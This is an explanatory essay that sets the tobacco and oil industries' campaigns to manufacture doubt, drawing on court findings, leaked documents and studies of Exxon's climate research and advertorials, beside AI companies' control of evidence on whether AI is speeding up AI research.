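# Manufactured doubt by tobacco and fossil-fuel companies as a precedent for AI companies

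## What is a manufactured-doubt campaign, and why compare AI companies to one?

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party pays to create or increase about a scientific finding. The term is most associated with the American tobacco industry, which from the 1950s paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look weaker than it was. Fossil-fuel companies later backed similar efforts against climate science, and researchers have described the same methods among makers of asbestos, pesticides, sugar and opioids. Some commentators now compare companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to these industries, because AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products and stand to gain or lose a great deal from how the public interprets it.

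A company that manufactures doubt can delay action without winning the scientific argument. The historian Naomi Oreskes, interviewed in *Science under fire from 'merchants of doubt'* (Cartillier, 2012), said that people who deny global warming need only raise enough questions for others to conclude that acting now would be premature. According to *Science for Sale* (Michaels, 2020), by the epidemiologist David Michaels, who headed the US workplace-safety agency under President Obama, company experts declare animal studies irrelevant, human data unrepresentative and exposure measurements unreliable, so that the proof of harm always falls short. Manufacturers tend to give in eventually, but only after years of sales.

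Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists disputed the evidence on global warming. They counted 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable people as defenders, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language, and gaining influence over government. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works covering eight industries and also found shared strategies, including skewing the published research and hiding the company's involvement in it. But Goldberg and Vandenberg chose cases that others had already documented well, so their list describes campaigns that came to light. Using tactics on the list also doesn't prove that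 a group is manufacturing doubt because, as they point out, health advocates with strong evidence sometimes exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences too.

The funding effect, selective reporting and corporate capture are related to manufactured doubt, but each can happen with or without a campaign. The funding effect is the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. Selective reporting means publishing or promoting only the true results that favour one conclusion. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes a similar case, in which a company researcher fed ladybirds maize engineered to carry an insect toxin and found almost all of them dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and pronounced the maize safe. Every figure in that second experiment could have been accurate.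 Corporate capture happens when public bodies or public debate come to serve a company's interests. Michaels gives the example of scientists who had built careers on defending chemicals for industry and, after Donald Trump's election, took posts running or advising the agencies that regulate those chemicals.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Scientists often disagree, and the minority is sometimes right. Miller's examples include Marshall and Warren, whose theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was marginal before it became the consensus. Michaels, though hostile to hired experts, accepts that scientists may properly try to prove one hypothesis in order to disprove another. So a definition of manufactured doubt that included every challenge to an accepted finding would be useless.

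Philosophers of science have tried to distinguish harmful from legitimate dissent by looking at the dissent itself. Biddle and Leuschner's *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015) proposes that dissent does harm when wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, and the public carries the risk while producers avoid it. Critics replied that denying that HIV causes AIDS does a lot of harm even though it works against drug companies' interests. Miller instead asks whether the dissent arose through a politically legitimate process, spreads risks fairly, and uses workable standards of evidence. Such criteria help an official decide whether to rely on a dissenting view, but they do not settle whether a company set out to deceive, which is the charge against the tobacco firms. Oreskes comes nearer to that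 charge with a test that combines bad faith with a conflict of interest. The standing objection, which Miller also reports, is that scientists have many motives and it is hard to judge what counts as bad faith.

A company has run a manufactured-doubt campaign if it privately accepted the evidence, publicly disputed it, and organised or paid for the spread of doubt. This three-part test keeps the idea of bad faith but ties it to conduct that can be proved from records.

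The case of the statistician R. A. Fisher shows why all of this is necessary. Fisher had done more than almost anyone to establish the randomised experiment, in which chance decides who or what receives a treatment. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) granted that the first British findings on smoking made a good case for further investigation, but complained that later studies had only repeated the same kind of observation. Nobody could randomly assign teenagers to smoke, so the studies could not rule out some other factor that caused both the habit and the disease. He also thought it possible that a precancerous irritation of the lungs led people to smoke. He asked for research on inhaling, because in the first British survey fewer of the cancer patients than of the other patients said that they inhaled.

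Such questions are legitimate, but Fisher was wrong, and the evidence against him was already strong. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that in 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". In *When Genius Errs*, Stolley faults Fisher for being unwilling to examine all the data, and notes that Fisher smoked and consulted for the tobacco industry.

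Fisher publicly disputed the evidence that smoking caused cancer and took the industry's money. The historian Robert Proctor suspects that he was merely naive, whereas the cigarette executives had ample evidence of the danger, according to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022). If Proctor is right, Fisher's doubt was sincere, though badly argued and useful to the people who paid him, and any deceit was by companies that knew better. Oreskes makes a similar point about climate sceptics. Some receive industry money, but she thinks most act from politics, ideology or a wish for attention. The test applies to the company because a company can run a dishonest campaign using sincere people.

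Public denial matters because a firm deceives nobody if it accepts bad news in private and then admits it publicly. An executive who simply denies the evidence may be lying, but listeners can discount what a seller says about his own goods. Paying for the spread of doubt matters because listeners find it harder to discount a famous statistician. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* similarly attributes the harm to skewed science combined with effective public dissemination.

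The test misses some misconduct because it depends on what a company accepts in private. Managers may persuade themselves not to believe the evidence. A company may also avoid finding out, and Legg and colleagues' review lists preventing risky research from taking place as one strategy. A company that does this has no findings to accept in private.

### How the campaigns came to light

Outsiders can read a company's advertisements and press statements immediately, but they usually need its internal papers to learn what its managers believed. In the tobacco case, those papers took about forty years to become public. In 1994, according to the UCSF Library, an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand confidential pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent one set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco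 (UCSF), who gave it to the university library. The company sued to remove the papers and lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of articles on these papers and on others from Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco.

Lawsuits then made far more documents public than the leak had. Several states sued the industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and through discovery each side in such a case can force the other to hand over relevant documents. Under its 1998 settlement with Minnesota, the industry had to place millions of documents in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. A wider settlement later that year with 46 state attorneys general required the major US companies to put their papers online as well. UCSF opened its archive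 in 2002 with 40 million pages. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the top companies had broken racketeering law by misleading the public for years, and the companies had to keep releasing litigation documents until 2021. *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the archive held 136.5 million pages, by then from several industries.

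Tobacco companies' internal papers revealed the motives behind conduct that had looked respectable. For example, the companies had long promoted voluntary marketing codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major British-based company, as proof that the companies knew such agreements did not work and favoured them to avoid binding rules. The archive is incomplete, however. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* found that companies still withheld some key documents by claiming legal privilege and confidentiality, and *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its account as conservative because tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents.

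A few scholars have done the most to explain the pattern. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a group of prominent scientists, several with Cold War credentials, through disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Proctor, who wrote *Golden Holocaust* (2011), studies ignorance as something that people produce. The MIT Press Reader's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda* introduces a conversation in which he and a colleague discuss methods such as "decoy" research, which draws attention away from the awkward question. Michaels has written chiefly about the consulting firms that sell companies a scientific defence of their products. Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine, argues that cigarette makers invented the modern problem of conflicts of interest in science when they drew academics into their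 campaign in the 1950s.

All of them rely on internal company records that outsiders did not have at the height of the campaigns. Goldberg and Vandenberg call legal discovery essential to their five cases and say that building such a case without it would be challenging. Companies have also had time to learn that discovery can expose their records. The strategies that Legg and colleagues catalogue include limiting internal communication on lawyers' advice and storing scientific documents where a court is unlikely to reach them. The lack of an incriminating memo from a company today is therefore only weak evidence that the company is honest, though it is not evidence of guilt either.

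### What the AI companies know

The AI developers most relevant to the comparison are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They train large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

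Some of that work is building AI itself. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments and looking for faults. If AI speeds up this research enough, each model could help produce a better one sooner, which would speed up the research further. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which this feedback loop makes AI systems improve very quickly, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Whether it would happen is disputed, partly because research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run, and faster programming does little to speed those up.

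Acceleration evidence is evidence on whether AI R&D automation is speeding up AI progress. It includes the share of a company's code that AI writes, the time researchers save, the length of task a model can finish unaided, and how quickly each generation of models improves on the last. Some of these measures can rise while others don't. For example, AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its progress if its researchers spent their days waiting for computing power.

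The companies hold most of this evidence. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see the unreleased model that staff already use, the logs of its work, or the experiments that failed. The hardest thing to learn from outside is how fast the research would have gone without AI, which even a company's own staff can only estimate. The public therefore sees mostly what the developer chooses to release. One regular source is the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with it. It may record whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Different rules apply to the S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The company faces legal liability for false statements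 in it.

### Why the comparison is awkward

A cigarette maker never gained from telling people that its product was powerful and dangerous, because smokers, shareholders, juries and health officials would all have taken it as bad news. Goldberg and Vandenberg found that manufacturers of doubt used different tactics on scientists, officials, courts and the public, but the tobacco companies wanted all four to believe the same thing about harm. Anyone who suspected the industry of distorting the evidence therefore knew that the distortion would understate the harm.

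An AI company may gain from the kind of admission that would have ruined a cigarette maker. If its managers say that their models are becoming powerful enough to speed up the creation of the next ones, investors may see a reason to buy and regulators a reason to impose controls. This is the two-audience problem, in which one claim reaches two groups that reward opposite answers. The company could overstate the pace of progress to investors and understate it to regulators without saying anything false, by stressing a different true result to each.

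The state of the evidence also differs. *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, an online essay on the comparison, observes that tobacco companies sold doubt after enough was already known, while the argument over AI is happening as companies are still building the technology, with some of the field's founders among those raising the alarm. Because a company cannot privately accept a finding that nobody has yet established, private acceptance has to mean something narrower for acceleration evidence than it did for lung cancer: what a company's staff had measured or expected at a given date, compared with what the company was telling each audience at the time.

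## What did the tobacco companies know, and what did they tell the public?

Evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer had been building for more than a decade before American manufacturers responded with a joint campaign. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper on the association in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Kessler (2006), the judge in the government's case against the industry, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached a consensus only with the 1964 report of the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public-health official. For the first ten years of the campaign, a company could truthfully say that scientists disagreed.

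Until 1953, cigarette makers competed on health claims. In 1946, Brown & Williamson hired the baseball star Babe Ruth to promote its Raleigh brand and claimed that no other leading cigarette was safer. In December 1953, the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response to public alarm. They hired a public relations firm and agreed not to present any brand as less risky than the others, according to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), which reviewed Kessler's ruling. The firm's planning memorandum ruled out any claim that a filter, toasting or extra length made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". The agreement protected every brand, because an advertisement that calls one cigarette safer implies that the rest are dangerous.

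John Hill, who headed the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. Some scientists already doubted the link, and the industry could give them money and attention.

On 4 January 1954 the companies bought a full page in newspapers across the country for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They claimed that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes. They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to pay jointly for research into every aspect of tobacco and health.

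The authorities did disagree in 1954. But the companies' statement of belief was honest only if they believed it, and their promise of research was honest only if they meant to look for the answer. Readers had no way to check either. The D.C. Circuit called the industry's stance its "open question" position and found that the companies kept to it for more than forty years.

### How the research committee worked

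To carry out the promise, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In 1954 it hired Robert Hockett as associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry created to fund research supporting its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, notes that the committee changed its name to the Council for Tobacco Research after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. The manufacturers also founded the Tobacco Institute, a trade association that handled publicity and ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge". They chose the members of both bodies and put their own executives on the boards.

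The committee looked like an ordinary research foundation, with a scientific director and a Scientific Advisory Board. But it also paid for "special projects", which, according to the D.C. Circuit, were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits and to support the industry's public statements. Lawyers took part in these projects and had their own special accounts for other research.

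In the introduction to her opinion, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that lawyers also told scientists what research they should and should not do, and vetted scientific papers to protect the industry's interests. She wrote that they looked for friendly scientists, gave them grants and very large fees, and often hid the connection. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) had already examined the practice, using leaked Brown & Williamson papers and memoranda between industry lawyers.

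A tobacco company's lawyers have reason to avoid the experiments that scientists would choose to settle whether smoking causes cancer, because the other side in a lawsuit could demand the results. If lawyers help choose the projects, a council can pay for a great deal of competent research without getting closer to an answer.

In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them and that the council had fulfilled them over several decades. Some of the council's research may well have been sound, but that would not rebut Kessler's findings about the lawyers, which concern how the industry chose its projects and witnesses and what it did with the results.

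The committee also replied in public whenever bad news appeared. In 1955 E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn reported on a study that followed 188,000 men aged 50 to 70. The ratio of proven lung cancer deaths between men who smoked forty cigarettes a day and non-smokers was 90 to 1, according to *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a newspaper report of that year. The committee's chairman answered that the study had not established cause and effect.

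Two years later Surgeon General Leroy Burney stated that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The committee replied that "Statistical association does not prove cause and effect", according to ABA Journal's *Surgeon general links smoking and lung cancer*. It complained that nobody had carried out a study on human subjects, though it knew nobody would ever permit one. Fisher made a similar objection in 1958, and the American Medical Association was still publicly sceptical, so the committee's answer must have sounded reasonable to many newspaper readers.

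Burney's warning had little effect on sales. American cigarette consumption did not peak until 1981, at more than 600 billion a year. The committee's replies can't fully explain this, since people had other reasons to keep smoking, including addiction.

### What the companies wrote in private

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo about the coming Surgeon General's report and the damage it might do to the industry. The memo was among the papers "Mr. Butts" sent to Glantz. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, it is critically important because it indicates that top executives already knew about the dangers of smoking. The D.C. Circuit, summarising all the trial evidence, wrote that the manufacturers knew from the 1950s onwards that smoking caused disease and grew more certain as they did more research.

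After the Surgeon General's report, the industry could no longer rely on a real disagreement among scientists. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces a later trade article that described talk within the industry of a "saturation" publicity campaign to "re-establish" the controversy over smoking and health, which implies that the controversy had ended.

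The phrase "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal. Some accounts do not name the company, such as Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), which attributes the phrase only to a tobacco industry memo. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the nine-page document is in the Brown & Williamson collection of the UCSF archive, with serial numbers 690010951 to 690010959. The author is uncertain. SourceWatch guesses that it was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, because a memo from John Burgard, an executive vice president, ordering the project has a neighbouring serial number.

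The proposal was to print arguments about smoking and disease in cigarette advertisements. It described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a way to establish a controversy. The company then drafted such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

The memo shows that the company set out to create doubt. It doesn't quite show that the company knew cigarettes were deadly, although people often treat it as a confession of that. A neighbouring document lists the proposal's objectives, the first of which was to free millions of people from "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer". The marketing staff may have believed the conviction was false, or they may have been writing what their superiors liked to read. The evidence that the company's executives knew better has to come from other papers.

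Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, described the industry's strategy in a May 1972 memo to the Institute's president, Horace Kornegay. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Kessler's opinion, as quoted by SourceWatch. He proposed telling the public that other explanations of smokers' illnesses were at least as possible as smoking. Landman's *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reproduces one of these explanations, that smokers differ from other people in heredity and constitution, which is close to what Fisher had suggested. Another was that air pollution, viruses and food additives might be to blame.

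Panzer's description makes the industry look slightly better than it was. The companies had said in the Frank Statement that they believed their products were not injurious, and Kessler found that they falsely denied the harm for decades afterward. But Panzer was right that much of the campaign worked through suggestion, which is harder to disprove than a flat denial.

The trial evidence on several other subjects had the same form. The table follows the D.C. Circuit's summary.

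| Subject | What the companies knew or did in private | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and disease | Acknowledged as fact that smoking causes disease | Smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer, and more research was needed |
| Nicotine | Recognised that it is addictive and designed cigarettes to sustain the addiction | Denied that smoking was addictive and that they controlled nicotine levels |
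| Low-tar cigarettes | Knew by the early 1970s that smokers compensate by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes | Promoted low-tar brands as less harmful |
| Second-hand smoke | Became aware of a risk to non-smokers | Issued misleading statements and advertisements to make people doubt it |

For some time, the tobacco companies understood the problem with low-tar cigarettes better than health officials or regulators did. Smokers who switched to them to protect their health could still take in as much tar as before.

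### The second campaign: second-hand smoke

Evidence that smoke harmed non-smokers threatened the industry in a new way, because smokers could be said to have chosen the risk but their husbands and wives had not. Internal papers showed that the companies thought public opinion on second-hand smoke might decide whether the industry survived.

The manufacturers were also nervous about doing the research themselves. According to the D.C. Circuit, the papers describe the subject as sensitive, because no objective science supported the industry's position and its own studies might produce unfavourable results. So the manufacturers created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund and coordinate the work while appearing independent. They also used many foreign and international bodies to conduct sensitive research and produce science they could use in publicity.

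The industry also attacked existing studies. Research on non-smoking spouses had found that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by about 25 percent. Michaels explains that new studies would have taken years and cost millions, so the industry's strategists looked for ways to obtain the raw data from the existing ones, change some of the assumptions and make the result disappear. Someone who already knows the data can usually find an analysis in which such a modest increase vanishes, but a ratio of 90 to 1 would be much harder to remove.

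Michaels traces the later trade in such re-analyses back to tobacco. Companies and their consultants present them to regulators and courts as "sound science", a label that is hard to object to. They often do this through non-profit groups run by academics and funded by corporations.

Kessler concluded that the companies "publicly denied what they internally acknowledged" about second-hand smoke, as quoted in the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The association took part in the later remedies stage of the case. The companies told the court that many scientists inside and outside the industry remained unconvinced that second-hand smoke caused disease in adults, and that their websites now directed the public to the conclusions of health officials.

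### United States v. Philip Morris

In 1999 the US government sued nine manufacturers, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which forbids people to run an enterprise through a pattern of certain crimes. The government alleged 148 acts of mail and wire fraud. One was a press release in which the companies claimed to know of no valid scientific evidence that tar or nicotine caused any human illness. To win, the government had to prove that the companies had acted together in a scheme to deceive smokers and had done so on purpose.

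The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, and Kessler presided without a jury. She heard 84 witnesses in person, read testimony from another 162, and received almost 14,000 exhibits. Shortly before the trial, the court had granted part of a request to punish Philip Morris for losing or destroying evidence, and had found eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" at fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

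On 17 August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She found fraud on every subject in the table above, and found that the companies had falsely denied marketing to young people and had suppressed documents and research. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that internal papers had already shown that the industry ran its youth smoking prevention programmes to fight regulation, and that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking. Kessler rejected one allegation, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

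The companies argued that the Plaza Hotel meetings had led to no fraud and had little bearing on conduct in 2005. Packets had carried health warnings for nearly forty years, and by 1999 every defendant had admitted that smoking causes disease. They no longer publicly distinguished statistical evidence of a cause from proof of the biological mechanism. The 1998 settlement with the states already banned false statements about health. The companies also argued that the government had not proved that they intended to defraud anyone or that their statements had mattered to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes.

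Some of these points mattered legally, because RICO allows a court to prevent future violations but not to punish past ones. Kessler answered that the companies were still making misleading statements at the time of trial. The companies' admissions varied. Philip Morris said it agreed with the medical consensus, while Reynolds conceded only that smoking "in combination with other factors" causes disease in some individuals.

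The companies also paid for decades of publicity, which makes it hard to argue that the publicity had no effect on customers. By 2007 they had a related argument for use in lawsuits by sick smokers. According to Medical Xpress, the historian Robert Proctor summed it up as "everyone knew but no one had proof", meaning that anyone who took up smoking in 1962 had only himself to blame. Yet in 1962 the same companies were insisting that it was still an open question whether smoking was harmful.

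In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of Kessler's ruling and orders, but told her to dismiss the two trade bodies from the case and reconsider four points in the orders. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the U.S. Surgeon General.

The orders did not apply to Liggett, the smallest manufacturer. According to the appeals court, Liggett had joined the conspiracy but then left it by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer and by helping the government pursue the other manufacturers. The Los Angeles Times reported, less precisely, that Kessler had found Liggett not liable.

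### What shareholders heard

The government accused the companies of defrauding smokers, so the trial tested what they had told the public, not what they had told their shareholders. There is much less evidence about what shareholders were told. In February 1964, weeks after the Surgeon General's report, the trade press covered a letter to shareholders from Liggett & Myers's president about the previous year. According to the press cutting held by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (1964), he reported sales of about $503 million, slightly more than in 1962, and said that spending several million dollars on the new Lark cigarette had held back earnings in the second half of the year.

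That account describes the company's difficulties as commercial. Nothing in it suggests that investors received a franker view of the health evidence than smokers did, though one letter cannot show what every company said over forty years. By the early 1990s, some people at Philip Morris's annual meetings were speaking for shareholder resolutions that called for an end to tobacco, so investors there did hear critics make the case against the product.

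The companies had little reason to be more candid with shareholders than with the public. Proof of harm would have threatened sales and encouraged lawsuits, and anything they admitted to investors would soon have reached smokers and their lawyers. Most likely, investors heard the companies' public position or nothing at all, but this inference is based more on motive than on documents.

The companies told a different story in court. From 1999, Philip Morris accepted on its website that smoking causes disease and is addictive, but in lawsuits it kept arguing that nobody could prove either.

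### Applying the three-part test

The tobacco companies organised and paid for the spread of doubt through the research committee and the Tobacco Institute, and later through the Center for Indoor Air Research. They also publicly disputed the evidence, from the Frank Statement until the admissions of the late 1990s.

The companies' private acceptance of the evidence is harder to date. Kessler found that by 1953 they saw a need for joint action against the growing evidence, but they could have feared it without believing it. She also found that they began their false denials during the 1950s, when they recognised a link between smoking and disease in their own documents. The evidence of private acceptance is weaker for January 1954 than for 1963, when Yeaman was preparing for the Surgeon General's report. The campaign therefore meets the test by the early 1960s at the latest, and on Kessler's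 findings some years earlier. The campaign on second-hand smoke also meets it if one accepts her reading of the internal papers, which the companies disputed.

Going by those dates, the companies privately accepted the link before there was a scientific consensus on it. Independent researchers could still doubt it in good faith in 1960, but the companies were paying to spread that doubt after their own files had begun to contradict it.

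## How did oil companies contest climate science?

In the late 1970s Exxon's scientists began studying how carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels would affect the climate, and most of their forecasts proved accurate. Over the following decades Mobil and, after its 1999 merger with Exxon, ExxonMobil bought newspaper ads arguing that the science was too uncertain to act on. The contrast between this research and the ads looks like the tobacco case, but fewer internal papers are public, and climate science was much younger when the research began.

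### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In July 1977, Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on how CO2 warms the Earth by trapping heat. He showed a published graph projecting that CO2 from human activity would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). Exxon's research arm ran three major projects between about 1979 and 1982. It hired Andrew Callegari, a university researcher who had written about "climatically huge" temperature increases, and soon put him in charge of its CO2 work.

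In 1982 Exxon circulated a confidential briefing widely among its managers. It included an estimate that doubling CO2 could raise the average global temperature by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. But according to the briefing, there was no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was already warming, and scientists were unlikely to detect a trend before 1995.

Exxon had commercial reasons for doing this research. According to a 1980 company plan quoted in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), the work mattered because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels. In a 1982 letter, an Exxon employee wrote that the research gave the company the credentials to speak with authority. Exxon ended its major projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts, but its scientists kept modelling the climate and publishing their results.

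To check how accurate the forecasts were, Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for temperature projections that also stated the assumed CO2 levels or other causes of warming. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had produced twelve of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

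The researchers compared each projection with the warming observed from the year of the document to 2019, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They first compared degrees of warming per decade. But a scientist who understood the climate perfectly could still fail this comparison by misjudging how much fuel people would burn. A second measure therefore divides the change in temperature, ΔT, by the change in radiative forcing, ΔF, which is the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre:

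implied warming for doubled CO2 = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

The 3.7 is the forcing that a doubling of CO2 produces. When a document gave only CO2 concentrations, they calculated ΔF as 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the later one.

The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it matched the observations within the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed on the first measure and 12 on the second. Some documents included separate projections for high and low emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed on the first measure and 9 on the second. These results give the paper's headline range of 63 to 83 percent.

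Vague forecasts meet this pass mark easily, because observations rarely contradict a projection with a wide margin of error. The paper also gives a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100 percent. The company's projections averaged 67 percent on both measures, against 69 percent for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and on one measure did worse than a forecast of no change.

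Exxon's scientists agreed with independent scientists at the time. This is better evidence that the company's managers believed the forecasts than the forecasts' later accuracy, which nobody could have known in 1982. Their average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for the independent group, and the Exxon scientists' margin of error excluded zero human-caused warming. Between 1979 and 1985, Exxon's scientists repeatedly estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and the middle estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced a detectable human influence in 1995.

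### What the companies told newspaper readers

In 1980 Exxon drew up a communications plan aimed at "opinion leaders who are not scientists". In 1988 an Exxon employee proposed in an internal memo that the company emphasise the uncertainty in conclusions about the greenhouse effect. In public, oil companies contested climate science mainly through advertorials, which are paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles. Mobil had bought one in *The New York Times* every Thursday since 1972, at a discounted price of roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

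Supran and Oreskes compared 36 of these advertorials, published between 1989 and 2004, with the companies' internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and other publications, 187 documents in all. They classified each one by whether its writers acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. Because scientists were still unsure for much of the period, Supran and Oreskes treated doubts about whether warming was happening as reasonable in anything published up to 1990, and doubts about human responsibility as reasonable up to 1995. Those were the years when the IPCC first reached each conclusion.

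The percentages below cover only the documents that took a position. The last column combines documents that expressed only doubt with those that mixed doubt and acknowledgment.

| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Only acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed some doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 17% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 34% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
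| Internal, without the allowance for reasonable doubt | 32 | 18 | 17% | 83% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 88% |

The fourth row shows how much the figure for internal papers depends on the allowance. Without it, most internal papers are mixed, because Exxon's staff typically wrote that CO2 would probably warm the planet but doubted that the warming had begun. Even so, 81 percent of the advertorials expressed only doubt, so most of them left out the evidence for warming that the companies were discussing privately.

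At least one advertisement was also misleading about a particular result. An advertorial in 2000, headed "Unsettled Science", reproduced a real reconstruction of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, who made the reconstruction, called this use of his data "very misleading" because a single patch of ocean can't represent the planet. Few newspaper readers could have spotted this selective reporting.

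ExxonMobil has long replied that it never suppressed its research, and has pointed to more than 50 published papers. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to climate science, but they object that specialists read the papers while the advertorials reached millions.

### The dispute over the study

In 2020, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup published a formal response, *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. He objected that the study had covered less than 3 percent of the available advertorials. He also argued that its conclusion was invalid because the study blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. He cited a negative review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic who specialises in content analysis, the method the study used to classify texts.

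Supran and Oreskes answered in their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4 percent of the companies' advertorials in the newspaper took any position on global warming, so a sample drawn from all of them would mostly have covered other subjects. They had since learned of more relevant advertorials. In an *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), they examined 1,448 advertisements and found stronger support for their conclusion. They also disclosed that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write her review as part of its defence against lawsuits, which Swarup had not mentioned. This is a reason to check the review carefully, but it doesn't show that her criticisms are wrong.

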